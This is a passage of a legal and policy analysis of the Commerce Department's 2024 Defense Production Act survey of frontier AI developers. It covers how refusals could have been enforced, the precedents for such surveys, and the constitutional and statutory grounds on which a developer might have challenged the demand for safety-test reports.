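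BIS could have closed most of this gap without sworn testimony by asking in the survey what the company had left untested and whether any employee had raised a concern. A company that had the alarmed email but reported no employee concerns would have made a false statement. The catch-all topic of safety and reliability in BIS's draft was broad enough to cover both questions.

### A refusal, step by step

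Suppose a developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations received the survey on 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued it, and never replied. Suppose also that it had 30 days to answer, the period BIS later proposed for its quarterly questions. The other intervals below are guesses, and they are rather short for litigation.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Contempt fines |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | BIS sends the survey | None |
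| 25 February | The 30 days run out; prosecution becomes possible if the silence is willful | None |
| 11 March | BIS serves a subpoena with a 14-day deadline | None |
| 22 April | The Justice Department applies to a district court | None |
| 17 June | The judge orders the company to answer within 14 days | None |
| 15 July | The judge finds the company in contempt and sets a daily fine | Start the next day |

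The first daily fine would have come after nearly six months. A cluster at the executive order's reporting threshold could have finished the training run in weeks, so the company could have trained and released the model before the judge issued any order. An appeal could have added months, although the company would have had to obey the judge's order in the meantime unless a court suspended it.

Training costs are a useful comparison for the fines. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing used for training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A run above the reporting threshold would probably have cost at least as much. The contempt figures below use the Twitter schedule, and the false-statement figure assumes that the company lied rather than stayed silent.

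| Possible fine | Amount | Share of GPT-4's cost | Share of Gemini Ultra's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, section 705(c) alone | $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Refusal, company's real maximum | $200,000 | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| False statement, company's maximum | $500,000 | 0.64% | 0.26% |
| Contempt, three days | $350,000 | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Contempt, 11 days | $102.35 million | 131% | 54% |

Unless prosecutors could prove a large gain or loss, the criminal fine for a single offense would have been less than one percent of the cost of training either model. A company could have treated such a fine as a minor expense, though it would also have faced a conviction, and its executives would have risked prison. Contempt fines would have become comparable to the cost of training in the second week, but only if the judge doubled them each day. At a flat $50,000 a day, the company would have taken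 more than four years to pay as much as GPT-4 cost to train. The size of the contempt penalty would therefore have depended more on the judge's choice of schedule than on any figure in the DPA.

### Liability after the revocation

If that company had still been refusing to comply on 20 January 2025, Trump's revocation of the order would not automatically have protected it. When an order ends, the savings clause in section 706(b) of the DPA preserves suits and prosecutions over earlier violations, "whether theretofore or thereafter commenced", so prosecutors could have started a case after the revocation over the company's earlier refusal.

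The clause also applies when any section of the DPA ends, so the lapse in the autumn of 2025 did not remove liability for a 2024 offense. Prosecutors might not have needed the clause, because the duty to answer BIS's surveys is in section 702.4, which Trump did not revoke.

A civil case to obtain the answers would have been harder, because the government would still have needed a purpose under the DPA for its demand. After the president withdrew the instruction to collect reports on AI, a judge could reasonably have asked why the government still needed the answers. This objection is weaker in a criminal case, which concerns whether the company broke the law in 2024.

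The general time limit for federal prosecutions is five years. On the dates assumed above, it would run out in late February 2029, about five weeks after the next presidential inauguration. Until that inauguration, the decision to prosecute belongs to an administration that ended the reporting program on its first day and whose Attorney General controls all litigation under the DPA. It would be surprising if that administration prosecuted anyone.

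There may also be no company to prosecute for failing to reply. BIS wrote in September 2024 that it had collected the information through its survey, which suggests that some recipients, and perhaps all, had replied. But a company could have given false answers without BIS knowing.

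## Has Commerce ever had to enforce demands of this kind?

When Commerce described its AI survey in September and October 2024, it mentioned no refusal, subpoena or penalty. It also did not say how many companies had received or answered the survey. In its older surveys of other industries, officials told companies that the law required an answer, and most companies seem to have given one. No prosecution for ignoring a BIS survey has become well known.

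### The AI survey of January 2024

BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. It did not name or count them in its September 2024 Federal Register notice. Its estimate that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds suggests that few received the survey, though companies that only planned to build such a model could have added to the number.

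It is unclear whether BIS also surveyed companies that owned large computing clusters but built no models. BIS described the recipients only as developers, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, described responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". Both descriptions would be accurate if the recipients included firms such as Google and Microsoft, which build models and also rent out computing power. A data-center operator with no model may never have received the survey, although Biden's order covered its cluster.

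BIS did not include the survey questions in its notice, so what is known of them comes from officials. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. In October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed what companies had reported, which was the results of their red-team tests, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. BIS very likely asked about the protection of model weights too, because it wrote that the survey had collected the information section 4.2(a) called for.

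Companies had no common method for the tests they reported. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) explained that they had committed to certain categories of safety test, but NIST had not yet written a standard. Two developers could have tested for the same danger in different ways and both reported a low risk, and BIS would have found it hard to call either answer inadequate. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that companies needed "to meet that bar". The survey could not hold companies to that bar because Biden's order contained no approval step.

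At least some companies answered. In its September notice, BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey", and in October Commerce announced that the developers had reported. Neither statement means that every company replied in full. Commerce made the October statement in a list of achievements for the order's first anniversary, which was unlikely to mention a company that had refused.

BIS called the questionnaire a "pilot survey" in its press release on the proposed rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The survey was still legally compulsory, but an agency has less reason to go to court over a late or thin answer to a survey it regards as a trial.

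Outsiders cannot check the answers because BIS treats them all as confidential. Anyone who willfully discloses one in breach of the rules faces up to $10,000 in fines and a year in prison, the same penalty that the DPA sets for a company that willfully refuses to answer. In July 2024, Holmes filed a Freedom of Information Act request with Commerce (*AI disclosures*, 2024) for the reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had reported under the order. NIST replied, but the public page for the request contains none of the reports. Holmes chose the six companies, so their names don't show who received the survey.

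Court enforcement would have been easier to see than companies' answers to the survey. BIS could have sent a subpoena and received a reply without anyone outside noticing. If the Justice Department had asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, there would normally have been a public case file, although judges sometimes seal these files. The lack of any known case is therefore fair evidence that no company fought the survey in open court, but BIS may still have sent subpoenas. Trump also revoked the order 360 days after BIS issued the survey, which left limited time for a dispute to reach a judge.

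One lawsuit from this period concerned the reporting duty, but Commerce was the defendant. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, requested records about Biden's order in November 2023 and sued Commerce and NIST for them in January 2024, according to its *Complaint* (2024). A Commerce Department letter (2023) acknowledging the request shows that the group wanted to know which statute let the government demand reports from AI developers. The foundation sued 16 days before BIS issued the survey, so the case could not have been about a refusal to answer it.

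### Precedents for the survey

The government first used section 705 during the Korean War, when the DPA also authorized price controls. The Office of Price Stabilization, which administered the controls until they ended in 1953, used the section to examine sellers' records, and some disputes over its demands reached federal courts. These disputes are a weak guide to how Commerce would treat an AI developer, because the price officials were looking for sellers who had broken the law, whereas BIS collects information for studies and may want the same company's cooperation again.

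A closer precedent dates from 2011, when BIS required telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks. It also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of unauthorized equipment, because officials feared Chinese spying. As with the AI survey, BIS sought sensitive information about security from large companies, and those that refused could face criminal penalties. As far as is publicly known, no company was prosecuted, and BIS did not publish a response rate.

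During the global chip shortage in 2021, Commerce invited chip makers and their customers to voluntarily answer questions about inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Raimondo warned that she would use compulsory powers if companies did not cooperate. In January 2022, Commerce reported that it had received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. That is a good turnout, but the invitation was open, so a response rate can't be calculated. Raimondo's warning probably persuaded companies to take part, but some still withheld details about individual customers that Commerce wanted.

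The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also ran a compulsory survey of the microelectronics industry, for a report to Congress on weaknesses in the supply chain. The survey asked about mergers, production capabilities, critical inputs and research, among other subjects. In a 2022 filing, BIS told the companies it had contacted that federal law required them to complete the survey, and invited others to volunteer. The invitation suggests that BIS did not expect widespread resistance.

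In January 2024, the month of the AI survey, BIS also began surveying companies about their use of legacy chips, the older types found in cars, appliances and weapons. It wanted to know how far American products depended on Chinese factories. Commerce published its findings that December, and about half of the companies that answered did not know where their chips came from. This finding, like the case of the developer that ran no tests, shows a limit on compulsion, because a company cannot report what it does not know.

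On the web page for some of its compulsory surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to treat any forecasts as speculative and to use them only for aggregate statistics. A similar promise to AI developers would have made it harder to prosecute a company whose training plans had changed after it reported them. The page does not give the number of survey recipients or replies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has surveyed much larger groups. It sent one survey, which covered critical minerals and cybersecurity among other subjects, to about 10,000 organizations that help maintain Air Force equipment. That figure is the number BIS expected to take part, so it doesn't measure compliance. In its supporting papers, BIS named rocket propulsion, semiconductors, healthcare and strategic materials as industries it had worked with successfully before. In its *Air Force Distribution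 Letter*, BIS told recipients that participation was mandatory, then added that it had worked with many sectors before and anticipated "similar cooperation".

### Why BIS spelled out the penalties

Until 2015, a company that received a survey had to look in the DPA itself for the penalties. That year BIS proposed a rule, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, to put its survey procedures and the consequences of noncompliance in one place. BIS said the rule would "facilitate compliance with surveys" and so produce more complete studies. The rule created no new penalties and, according to BIS, did not require anyone to supply information that the government could not already demand under the DPA.

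BIS gave no example of a refusal, a subpoena or a prosecution when it explained the final rule in the Federal Register (2015), which would have been a natural place to mention serious trouble with uncooperative companies. Its emphasis on "accurate and timely completion" suggests that late and incomplete answers were the more common problem. The rule covers these at some length, setting out when BIS may grant extensions, when it may excuse a company and what counts as an inadequate answer.

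The proposal was open for comment for two months and received two comments. One person argued that the DPA might be outdated and claimed that the government had used it in 2011 to seize equipment from telecommunications companies. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the DPA in connection with criminal charges. The commenter had probably misunderstood the 2011 survey. The other comment was about insurance law. No company or trade association complained about the penalties, which would be surprising if BIS had been using them often.

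### The survey of November 2026

BIS still sends surveys under section 705. In the additive-manufacturing survey of November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon want to learn why approving 3D-printed parts for military use is slow and expensive. They are asking roughly 500 recipients about capital spending, machine use, material supplies and software, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

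The survey is almost certainly mandatory, because section 702.4 requires answers to every survey of this kind, although the announcement, as Newsroom America carried it, does not include the word "mandatory". The duty applies only to recipients, so a 3D-printing company that BIS did not contact does not have to respond.

BIS began sending notices on 16 November, 25 days before the DPA's likely expiry on 11 December. Unless Congress extends the act again, a company with a month to reply could have a deadline after the act has lapsed, which would make enforcement awkward.

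A commentary on the trade site 3DPrint.com, *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* (2026), suggested that most of the 500 companies probably depend on the Pentagon for business, and that "non-compliance would thus be bad business". It predicted that companies would answer, though some would worry about giving away secrets. Criminal penalties were not part of its argument.

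### Why there are no known prosecutions

The evidence mostly favors the simplest explanation, that companies are willing to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually surveys defense suppliers, who have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. For example, it sent its *Critical Facilities Survey* to locations with a Defense Department security clearance, which a company needs for classified work. Answering can also bring benefits. After a survey of the space industry, BIS sent more than 1,300 respondents information about government programs that could help them compete.

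Complying usually takes little work as well. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would survey 28,000 respondents, who would spend a total of 308,000 hours a year responding, an average of 11 hours each. The proposed AI reports would have taken each company about 30 times as long, but even that would have cost an AI developer little compared with a court case.

Before BIS sent them anything, the leading AI developers had shown they were willing to cooperate. In July 2023, several of them promised the White House they would test their models before release and share information about risks with governments. By October 2024, two had also agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, test new models before release. The developers also knew that BIS would keep their reports confidential and that a bad test result would not stop a release.

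The threat of punishment probably played a smaller part. It helps a manager justify spending time on a questionnaire, and the legal duty lets a company answer despite its confidentiality agreements. The 2021 chip request is the best evidence that a threat can work, since Raimondo publicly threatened the companies and nearly every major producer responded. But those companies also wanted the government's help with the shortage, so it is hard to tell how much the threat mattered.

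BIS also very likely leaves some refusals unpunished. If only 1 percent of 28,000 recipients ignored their surveys, there would be 280 cases a year, far more than the Justice Department would want to pursue over missing questionnaires. A small machine shop that never replies can therefore probably expect only reminders.

That reasoning applies much less to the AI survey. The list of recipients was short and the White House followed the program closely, so BIS would have noticed at once if a major developer hadn't answered, and would have had good reason to pursue it. But BIS is not known to have pursued a large, well-advised company that openly refused. A developer considering refusal in 2024 would have found no public example of BIS taking a company to court over a survey, and none of a company openly refusing and escaping punishment.

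## Could a developer have fought the demand in court?

A developer that received BIS's January 2024 survey could have sued to block it, or refused to answer and raised its objections once the government took it to court. No developer is publicly known to have done either. The people who called the demand unlawful were mostly members of Congress, state attorneys general and policy groups, who did not have to answer the survey. They mainly argued that Congress wrote the DPA to help industry supply the military, while Biden was using it to supervise AI safety. That was a serious argument, but a court would probably have upheld most of the survey.

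### When a company could have sued

Developers had nothing to challenge in court on the day Biden signed the order, because it instructed the Commerce Department, not companies. Under BIS's existing rules, nobody has to respond until the agency issues a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024). The first opportunity came on 26 January 2024, when BIS issued one. The proposed rule would have created another only if BIS had made it final, because courts review final agency decisions, not drafts.

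A recipient would have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. The DPA exempts its regulations from that statute's rules for making regulations, but not from its chapter on judicial review.

The government would probably have argued that the case was premature. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to hear an early challenge to a tax summons because the recipient could raise every objection before facing a penalty. A developer could have credibly replied that waiting was risky, since prosecutors could charge a willful refusal under section 705(c) without first serving a subpoena. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Court let drug makers challenge a labeling rule early for much the same reason, as they had to choose between complying at once and risking prosecution.

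A cautious developer could have answered the survey and then sued. The Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) that handing over records does not end a dispute about them, because a judge can still order the government to return or destroy its copies.

The state attorneys general could not easily have sued in a developer's place, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury and no state had to fill in the questionnaire. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, likewise wrote that a challenge to the proposed rule would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies.

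### Safety supervision or an industry study?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, summarized the case against the order at a House hearing in March 2024. The transcript is in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said the United States already led the world in supplying AI, so there was no threat to supply for the DPA to address, and that even if there had been one, collecting reports would not have produced more AI. He added that the president could not use the DPA to skip ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called this use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal".

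Twenty Republican state attorneys general had already made a similar argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, whose office led the letter, they accepted that the president could order the production of materials for military defense, but not that he could supervise the development of a new technology.

Ashley Mehra, a law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, developed the argument most fully. In *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), she accepted that section 705 gives the president wide discretion, but only for "the enforcement or administration" of the DPA. In her reading, the DPA exists to make critical goods and services available for defense, presidents had mostly used it for tangible things such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators, and AI was not scarce. She thought the reports would mainly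 help officials design future regulation rather than study what industry can supply.

BIS answered this in its Federal Register notice by treating AI models as a component that defense manufacturers will need. It cited Congress's finding in the DPA that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support national defense. Foreign governments and industries were building advanced models into their defense products, so American manufacturers would also need models that were available, reliable and secure. On this view, asking about safety tests is an ordinary question about quality, like asking ammunition makers how often their rounds misfire.

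That answer is persuasive on supply, because section 705 authorizes studies of what industry is capable of, and officials can't know whether there is a shortage until they ask. Section 705 also does not require an emergency, and the DPA covers defense needs "during peacetime", in a passage that Mehra quotes. The argument in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's (2024) comment on the proposed rule, that AI was not an emergency that justified such powers, therefore fails too.

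The government also had precedents. BIS asked telecommunications companies about security incidents in 2011 and, as Bullock points out, assessed the AI industry in 1994. He adds that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes only loosely connected with weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Critics consider that episode an abuse. The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes, recalls in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that Senator Phil Gramm responded by calling the DPA potentially the most dangerous American law. Judges give some weight to a long practice that Congress has left in place while renewing the statute, though repeated use doesn't prove that a use is lawful.

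Some criticism concerned testing requirements that Section 4.2(a) did not contain. The attorneys general objected to mandatory testing, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute testified at the House hearing that developers would have to submit to tests run by the government. Mehra quoted aims such as labeling AI-generated content and protecting workers, which come from the order's general principles. Section 4.2(a)'s own stated purpose is to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

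NTU also doubted that AI had much to do with defense. It considered the risks of biological weapons and hacking unproven, and noted that a prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still unclaimed. That evidence became outdated in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard.

Mehra proposed that a court should look for a close connection, or "nexus", between the president's order and the purposes of the statute. She took the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down President Bill Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced strikers. But the court struck it down because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because it failed the nexus test. The test goes back to *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the same court upheld President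 Jimmy Carter's wage and price guidelines for contractors even though their connection to cheaper government purchasing was fairly loose. The AI survey would probably have passed such a lenient test.

Mehra also conceded that President Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order addressed specific threats and tangible defense needs. That is close to asking how companies protect their model weights from sophisticated attackers, or whether their models can write software exploits. The dispute then becomes largely about the reasons the government gave.

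BIS published its full defense rationale more than seven months after it sent the survey, which could have hurt it in court. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency had at the time. A developer suing in February 2024 could have demanded the statement of scope and purpose that BIS's own rules required before sending a survey. If that statement had mentioned only AI safety and not defense, the developer might have won, although BIS could have written a better one and sent the survey again.

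If the paperwork was sound, a judge would probably have upheld the questions about training plans, computing clusters and security without much difficulty. The questions about biological weapons had less to do with industrial capacity, but the judge could have upheld them as a matter of homeland security, which the DPA counts as national defense. The weakest part was the draft rule's catch-all request for other information on safety and reliability. BIS could have used it to ask about almost anything, and a judge might have limited it to questions with a defense purpose.

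### Was it a major question?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used clause to push power companies away from coal.

Section 705 had some of the same features. Congress wrote it in 1950, BIS had mostly used it for one-off surveys, and the proposed rule would have made companies report indefinitely. Mehra argued that compliance could be expensive and slow product releases. She also cited the 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 as a sign of political importance. Her argument has support from defense specialists who fear the effects of the same doctrine. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's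 publisher, imagines a future mobilization that stalls because defense contractors sue under the doctrine and have a strong case.

A mobilization order can take over a company's production, however, while a survey takes some of its staff's time. BIS expected the quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year, which would have cost $1.5 million at an assumed $300 an hour. The student loan cancellation that the Court rejected in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) was worth about $430 billion, nearly 300,000 times as much. Mehra acknowledged that she had no dollar figure for the cost of compliance. Although AI is of great political importance, the doctrine concerns the power that an agency claims, and BIS claimed only a power to ask questions.

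That distinction explains a dispute between Republicans and the Commerce Department over the reporting duty. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that it "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios. Saif Khan, a Commerce adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". NTU called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The critics would have been right, and the doctrine would have become a real obstacle, if BIS had told a company to delay a release until BIS had reviewed its answers, but nothing in section 4.2(a) gave BIS that power.

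It was also unclear in 2024 whether the doctrine applied to instructions from the president personally. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about this when reviewing Biden's vaccine mandate for government contractors. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, applied the doctrine in 2022. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington State, declined to apply it in 2023, though it later withdrew the ruling because the mandate had ended. A company can generally sue the federal government in its home district, so a developer based in Texas would have had a better chance with this argument than one based in San Francisco.

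The Supreme Court also ended the *Chevron* doctrine in June 2024, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge ruling after that date would have decided independently what section 705 meant. This would have weakened BIS's position less than most agencies', because Congress wrote "in his discretion" into the section.

No court ruled on the order's use of the DPA, so that use is not a precedent in the strict sense, but it may still matter in legal arguments. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, probably under Title I, Biden's order made it harder for the company to claim that the DPA does not cover AI at all, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

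### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from having to speak as well as from censorship, and courts have extended that protection to companies. The order's critics worried mostly about censorship. The attorneys general warned, in a passage that Fox News quoted, that the government might use its control over AI to suppress answers in the name of fighting "disinformation". At the House hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised "jawboning", which is informal pressure by officials on what companies let people say. The risk that officials might later misuse companies' answers to the survey would probably not have persuaded a judge to block it. A company pressured in this way could have sued over the pressure itself, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

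A developer would have done better to object to the questions themselves. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, so it applied its strictest test. BIS wrote in its notice that the government needed to know how developers were "training those models to respond to different kinds of inputs". If BIS had asked a company how its chatbot handled political falsehoods, the question would have been very similar to California's.

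Most of the survey, by contrast, covered facts, such as the location of a data center or the number of times a model gave useful instructions for making a toxin. BIS also had to keep the answers confidential, while California published its reports. Confidentiality matters because of *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The D.C. Circuit rejected the objection to reporting to the regulator alone. It declined to decide the objection to publication because the regulator had not yet published anything.

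Confidentiality alone would not have settled the First Amendment question. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them private. The state had made little use of the names and had accidentally put some of them online. Mace raised a related concern when she noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account. But the donors in *Bonta* feared harassment for their beliefs, and a company's test results involve no comparable freedom to associate. A developer would probably have lost a First Amendment challenge to the demand as a whole, but might have won the right not to answer a question about politically contested content.

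### Searches and trade secrets

NTU said the reporting duty violated developers' privacy and property rights. The privacy claim would have come under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Agencies that demand business records face a much easier test than police, who normally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a home.

The Supreme Court set the test for such demands in two cases. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), it enforced a subpoena for a newspaper's wage records although officials had no particular reason to think the paper had broken the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected to filing reports about their compliance with an earlier order. The Court ruled against them and held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the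 information is reasonably relevant. *Morton Salt* is the closer match because the government wanted newly written reports, as BIS did.

Under that test, the outcome of a challenge would have depended mostly on whether section 705 covered the survey. If it did, the questions were clearly relevant to a study of AI, and a company could have objected only to those that were too vague or too burdensome. A court might have rejected a demand for every message that any employee had written about a model's safety, but it would have enforced a request for the results of named tests.

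A developer had a better argument against prosecution for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that punished hotel owners who refused to show police their guest registers on the spot, because the owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker first. A developer could have argued that section 705(c) had the same defect, since it allows prosecution without a subpoena. The government would have replied that, unlike a hotel clerk facing a police officer, a company with weeks to answer a survey had time to go to court. That reply is reasonable, but it would have made it harder for the government to argue in another case that developers had sued too early.

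In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that officials generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of business premises without consent. BIS could have demanded a list of computing clusters fairly easily, but it would probably have needed a warrant to enter a data center without the operator's consent. It would not have needed evidence of a crime to get that warrant.

The property claim concerns trade secrets. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a company can be entitled to compensation if the government discloses secrets it expressly promised to protect. The DPA's confidentiality rules contained such a promise, though they let the president release information when withholding it would be contrary to national defense. So a developer could not have refused to hand over its secrets on this ground, but it might have claimed compensation if BIS had published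 them.

### The control number

The Paperwork Reduction Act could have given a developer its simplest defense. It bars penalties for ignoring a survey if the form lacks a valid control number from the White House's budget office, or if it does not state that people need not answer a survey without one. A person can raise this defense at any stage, including in court.

BIS planned to use an existing number, 0694-0119, for the quarterly reports. That number covers its industry surveys in general, some of which include "a few non-standard questions". Questions about whether a model can replicate itself are highly non-standard. An agency must also return to the budget office before it makes a substantive change to an approved collection. A developer could have argued that BIS was using an old approval for a new program, and that the number was therefore not valid for it.

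BIS could have replied that the approval was deliberately broad so that it could survey different industries without starting again each time. It considered the extra 5,000 hours too small to require a change to the overall estimate. They were about 1.6 percent of the 308,000 hours it estimated for all its surveys in 2025. Judges usually check whether the form displayed a current number, and seldom whether the budget office should have approved each question. The developer's argument would probably have failed unless BIS had left the number off.

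The Paperwork Reduction Act may also not have applied to the January 2024 survey. The act covers identical questions put to ten or more people or companies, and BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. If it sent the survey to fewer than ten, it might not have needed a control number. The Office of Management and Budget's regulations presume that a questionnaire sent to most of an industry reaches at least ten, but BIS could have tried to rebut that presumption. It could not have made this argument for the quarterly rule, because the regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as reaching ten people.

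Even a win on this point would have been temporary, because BIS could have obtained a proper number and sent the survey again. It could not, however, have punished anyone for ignoring the first version.

### Why no developer is known to have sued

The companies that had the right to sue did not share the critics' basic objection. Bullock found that Anthropic's comment on the proposed rule asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI went a little further and wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. That condition would have held BIS to the purpose stated in section 4.2(a), which was also the easiest to defend in court.

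Trade groups took a similar position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, supported the order's attempt to balance safety with innovation but was concerned about quarterly reporting. Some advocacy groups supported the rule or wanted a stronger one. Encode Justice, a youth organization, supported it in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and recommended broader reports, a confidential channel for AI workers and a registry of chips.

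Suing would also have cost a developer more than answering the survey, and the developer would have had to explain publicly why it did not want the government to see its safety tests.

Opponents of the order therefore worked mainly through politics. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, did not question Biden's intentions but wanted Congress to legislate instead. In March 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024) urged a House subcommittee to examine presidents' use of the DPA for non-defense purposes. NTU wanted Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to approve new interpretations of the DPA. Democrats on the House committee defended the order. Their invited witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, told Mace that Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not acted.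 Her description of the politics was fair, but the government would not have wanted to repeat it in court, where a president needs a power that Congress has already granted.

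## What could officials do with a report of dangerous results?

Suppose a developer tested a new model on volunteers with no laboratory training and found that it substantially helped them to make a biological weapon. The company then added filters that blocked most, but not all, dangerous requests, and reported everything truthfully in BIS's survey. Officials would have learned of a serious danger, perhaps before anyone else outside the company, but Biden's order gave them no power to stop the company from releasing the model the next day.

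### Where the report would have gone

BIS would first have checked whether the answer was complete and adequate, as section 702.4 requires. That test applies to the answer rather than the model, so a detailed account of dangerous results would have passed.

The order gave BIS no task to carry out after it received a report of dangerous results. Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required the Commerce Secretary to make companies "provide" information and "report" computing clusters. The words "license", "approve", "release" and "deploy" do not appear in that section. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence about the thresholds, but she did not have to consult or inform them about a bad test result. Commerce had no deadline for reading the reports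 and no duty to reach a finding about any model.

The order also set no safety standard. A company had to describe what it had done "to meet safety objectives", but Biden did not define those objectives, so each company could choose its own. The developer in this example would have described its leaky filters, while one with no filters would have had nothing to describe and would have broken no rule. NIST's guidance would not have supplied a standard, because Biden asked for guidelines to help developers run red-team tests, not for a score that a model had to reach.

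A company also did not have to wait for a reply before releasing a model. Section 4.2(a) required information "on an ongoing basis" and did not tie it to a release date, although Joe Buccino, a retired Army colonel and AI research analyst, described the order in Federal News Network's *Red Teams, watermarks and GPUs* as making large companies share their results before they officially released a system. BIS's proposed quarterly rule set deadlines for answering questions but would not have stopped a company from releasing the model in the meantime.

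Section 706 of the DPA would not have helped officials, because it covers only violations of the act, and releasing a dangerous model after an honest report did not violate it.

Biden attached stronger powers to other parts of the order. In section 4.2(e), he let Commerce use emergency economic powers to carry out the rules on foreign cloud customers, but he did not extend those powers to the reporting duty in section 4.2(a). In section 4.4(b), he told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, so a laboratory that ignored this requirement could lose its funding.

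President Biden asked only for advice about AI models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Section 4.4(a) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days, until late April 2024, to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might pose such risks. Biden would have had much less reason to ask if the Commerce Department could already halt such a model. Homeland Security finished its report in 2024, but no licensing rule followed.

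Dangerous results are most worrying if the developer planned to post the model's weights online, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy and users can remove its safeguards. Biden asked for a public consultation and recommendations here too, in section 4.6. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that ran the consultation, advised the government in July 2024 to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights yet.

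### How BIS planned to use the results

BIS listed its intended uses when it explained the proposed rule in its September 2024 Federal Register notice. They all concern the supply of AI for national defense. The middle column below is a guess at what each use would have meant for the bioweapon report.

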